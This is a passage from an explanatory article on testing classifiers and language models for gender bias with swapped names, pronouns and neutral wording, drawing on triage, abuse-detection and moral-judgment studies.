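|---|---|---|
| Pronoun | She asked for a refund. | He asked for a refund. |
| Title | Ms Clark asked for a refund. | Mr Clark asked for a refund. |
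| Kinship term | My aunt asked for a refund. | My uncle asked for a refund. |
| Job noun | The waitress asked for a refund. | The waiter asked for a refund. |
| Name | Anna asked for a refund. | Adam asked for a refund. |

### Gender words and names in emergency triage

*EQUITRIAGE* tests gender words and names separately. Its cases are summaries of real visits to a Boston emergency department, each with an invented first name. Language models assign each patient an urgency level from 1 (most urgent) to 5.

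The researchers excluded obstetric visits and patients who left before anyone had seen them. Without the 22 sex-linked cases, their sample gave 9,346 pairs. For the patient "Keisha, 59-year-old female", the three edits were:

- **Name and gender:** "DeShawn, 59-year-old male"
- **Gender words only:** "Keisha, 59-year-old male"
- **Name only:** "Aaliyah, 59-year-old female"

The study made all three edits for two of its five models. The ratio in the table is the number of flips that made the female version less urgent divided by the number that made the male version less urgent.

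| Edit | Gemini 3 Flash: flip rate | Gemini 3 Flash: ratio | DeepSeek-V3.1: flip rate | DeepSeek-V3.1: ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name and gender | 11.7% | 1.34 | 12.0% | 2.15 |
| Gender words only | 19.2% | 1.00 | 11.0% | 1.57 |
| Name only | 18.5% | 0.82 | 9.9% | 1.02 |

When both the name and the gender words were changed, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in about 8.2% of pairs and the male version less urgent in 3.8%, a net shift of 4.4 percentage points against women. Changing only the gender words gave a net shift of about 2.4 points for DeepSeek and none for Gemini. The researchers conclude that Gemini's bias comes from the combination of name and gender, while DeepSeek also responds to the gender words on their own.

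The result for Gemini is less certain. Changing both the name and the gender words flipped fewer answers than changing either alone. The researchers suggest that a matching name makes the model's answers more stable. But they ran the two partial edits through a different hosting service from the main study, which may have caused some of the flips. Another edit, which removed both name and gender, used the same service as the partial edits and also flipped 18.0% of answers. The DeepSeek tests all used one service.

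The name-only edit tests whether the model responds to a change of name within one gender, because *Keisha* and *Aaliyah* are both women's names. Its ratio therefore doesn't measure the effect of a name's gender. Comparing the copies "Keisha, 59-year-old male" and "DeShawn, 59-year-old male" would isolate that effect, since they differ only in the name.

#### A missing baseline and a useful substitute

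*EQUITRIAGE* did not measure how often rewording alone changes the answers. The researchers decided in advance to treat flip rates below 5% as random variation. To check this threshold, they ran 500 cases through Gemini twice, and 0.4% of the answers changed. They did not repeat the check for the other models.

The study's "blind" condition can partly replace it. In that condition, the researchers removed the name, age and gender from both texts in each pair, which should make them identical. Any flips must then come from variation between runs.

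| Model | Flip rate after name and gender swap | Flip rate with identical texts | Ratio after swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11.7% | 0.5% | 1.34 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 9.9% | 4.8% | 1.11 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 11.9% | 2.15 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 12.7% | 13.5% | 0.92 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 43.8% | 63.5% | 0.92 |

Only Gemini and GPT-4.1 Nano changed their answers clearly more often after a swap than when given identical texts. This comparison is approximate because removing the patient's age may make a model's answers less stable, but it still undermines the researchers' conclusion that all five flip rates exceed random variation.

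The direction of DeepSeek's flips is evidence of a gender effect, but the flip rate is not. For chest pain, DeepSeek rated the female version less urgent in 91 flips and the male version less urgent in only 10.

### What a neutral version adds

A gap between the female and male versions does not show which of them is unusual. A classifier may react to female words, to male words or to both. If F, M and N are the scores of the female, male and neutral versions, the gap has two parts:

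F − M = (F − N) + (N − M)

Suppose an abuse classifier scores the female version of a sentence 0.30, the male version 0.17 and the neutral version 0.18. The female version scores 0.12 above the neutral one, and the male version only 0.01 below it. That would suggest that the classifier reacts mainly to female words.

In *Measuring Gender Bias in Natural Language Processing*, Sobhani, Sengupta and Delany (2023) found a similar pattern in classifiers for abusive tweets. They wrote 1,002 template sentences for each of three groups, using sets of words such as *woman*, *man* and *adult*. They trained a small neural network on each of three collections of tweets. The table shows the probability that a harmless sentence from a group scores lower than an abusive sentence from the other groups. A low value means the classifier scores the group's harmless sentences too high.

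| Training collection | Female | Male | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate Speech | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| HateSpeech and Offensive | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Abusive Tweets | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The classifiers treated neutral sentences much like male ones in only the first two of the three collections. In the third, they did well on female, male and neutral sentences by the same measure, but another measure showed that neutral sentences tended to receive lower abuse scores than the other two groups.

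The neutral words may also have side effects. *Nibling*, the replacement for *niece* and *nephew*, is a word few people use, and *they* can be plural. Sobhani and colleagues also examined 13 of their neutral words in the classifiers' pretrained word representations and found that ten, including *parent* and *child*, were closer to *he* than to *she*. A neutral version is still a useful third point of comparison, but its score may differ from what the classifier would give if it ignored gender.

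The training data add some uncertainty. Because neutral wording was rare in the tweets, the researchers used a program to neutralise 60% of the tweets it could rewrite. They did not check whether the original labels still fitted after the rewriting. The classifiers also missed more than half of the abusive template sentences, a sign that the templates are not much like the tweets.

#### Non-binary is not the same as neutral

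A version that describes someone as non-binary specifies their gender, while a neutral version leaves it out. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, tested explicitly non-binary versions on nine language models. The models classified claims such as "I deserve a raise from my company because I work hard" as fair or unfair. The researchers used subject-only swaps, rewriting 550 claims with different subjects and keeping everyone else's gender the same.

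All nine models labelled claims about men "fair" less often than claims about women, by 2.4 to 14.0 percentage points. Most models labelled claims about non-binary people "fair" more often than either. For GPT-4o mini, for example, the rate for non-binary people was 5.2 points higher than for women and 9.8 points higher than for men.

Some of the non-binary advantage may come from the wording. A third-person claim about a woman begins with *she*, while the non-binary version begins "They, a non-binary person". The extra phrase is unusual, and the study has no paraphrase baseline to measure its effect. Fernandes and colleagues suggest instead that texts about non-binary people often discuss equality and justice, which models may associate with fairness, but their experiments don't test this.

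The study also compares pronouns with names. For Grok 4 Fast, replacing *she* with a woman's name lowered the share of "fair" labels by about 2 percentage points, while changing *you*, addressed to a woman, to *she* raised it by 17 points. The name versions repeat the name where the others repeat the pronoun, as in "Ethan deserves a big raise because Ethan brings in lots of clients", so the name itself may not have caused even the 2-point drop.

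### When a short list shows no difference

If a tester swaps only pronouns and finds no difference in the output, the classifier may still use gender, because names, clothing, occupations and topics can also suggest a person's gender and stay the same in both versions.

Suppose a classifier's score rises by *p* when the pronouns are female, by *n* when the name is female, and by *t* when the topic is more common in texts about women. For a text about Anna's maternity leave, the scores are:

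original: p + n + t

after swapping the pronouns: n + t

The difference between the two scores is *p*, the effect of the swapped words. If *p* is 0, the test shows no difference, even if the name raises the score by 0.05 (*n*) and the topic raises it by 0.08 (*t*). Swapping the name as well would reveal the name's effect, but no swap can reveal the topic's effect without changing the topic.

The classifier may also use pronouns only when a text has no stronger clue to gender. It might score "Anna lost her keys" and "Anna lost his keys" the same because it takes the gender from *Anna*, but score "She lost her keys" and "He lost his keys" differently.

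In the blind condition of *EQUITRIAGE*, the two texts in each pair are identical, as if the swap list were empty. DeepSeek's ratio fell from 2.15 to 1.00 in this condition, and the researchers interpret the drop as evidence that its directional bias was removed. But identical texts should give a ratio near 1 however the model treats gender. If a medication suggests that the patient is a woman, it does so in both copies, so the comparison cannot show whether the model responds to it.

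A prompted model's null result can also depend on its instructions. *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (2025) found that language models used *they* more and *he* less when the prompt signalled that gender was being evaluated. That study covers pronoun generation, but instructions can also affect classification. When *EQUITRIAGE* told the models to ignore demographics, Gemini's ratio fell from 1.34 to 1.10, while Mistral's flip rate rose from 12.7% to 34.3%. Testers should therefore use the prompt the classifier will have in normal use.

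A tester who used a short list of gendered words should state which words it covered. A test that swaps only pronouns can show that swapping them did not change the scores, but not that the classifier does not use gender. The tester can then add titles, kinship terms and matched names, one kind at a time, to see whether the result holds for them.

The tester can check for other clues to gender by removing all the listed words and training a separate program to predict gender from the remaining text. If the program does much better than chance, the text still contains such clues, although the classifier under test may not use them.
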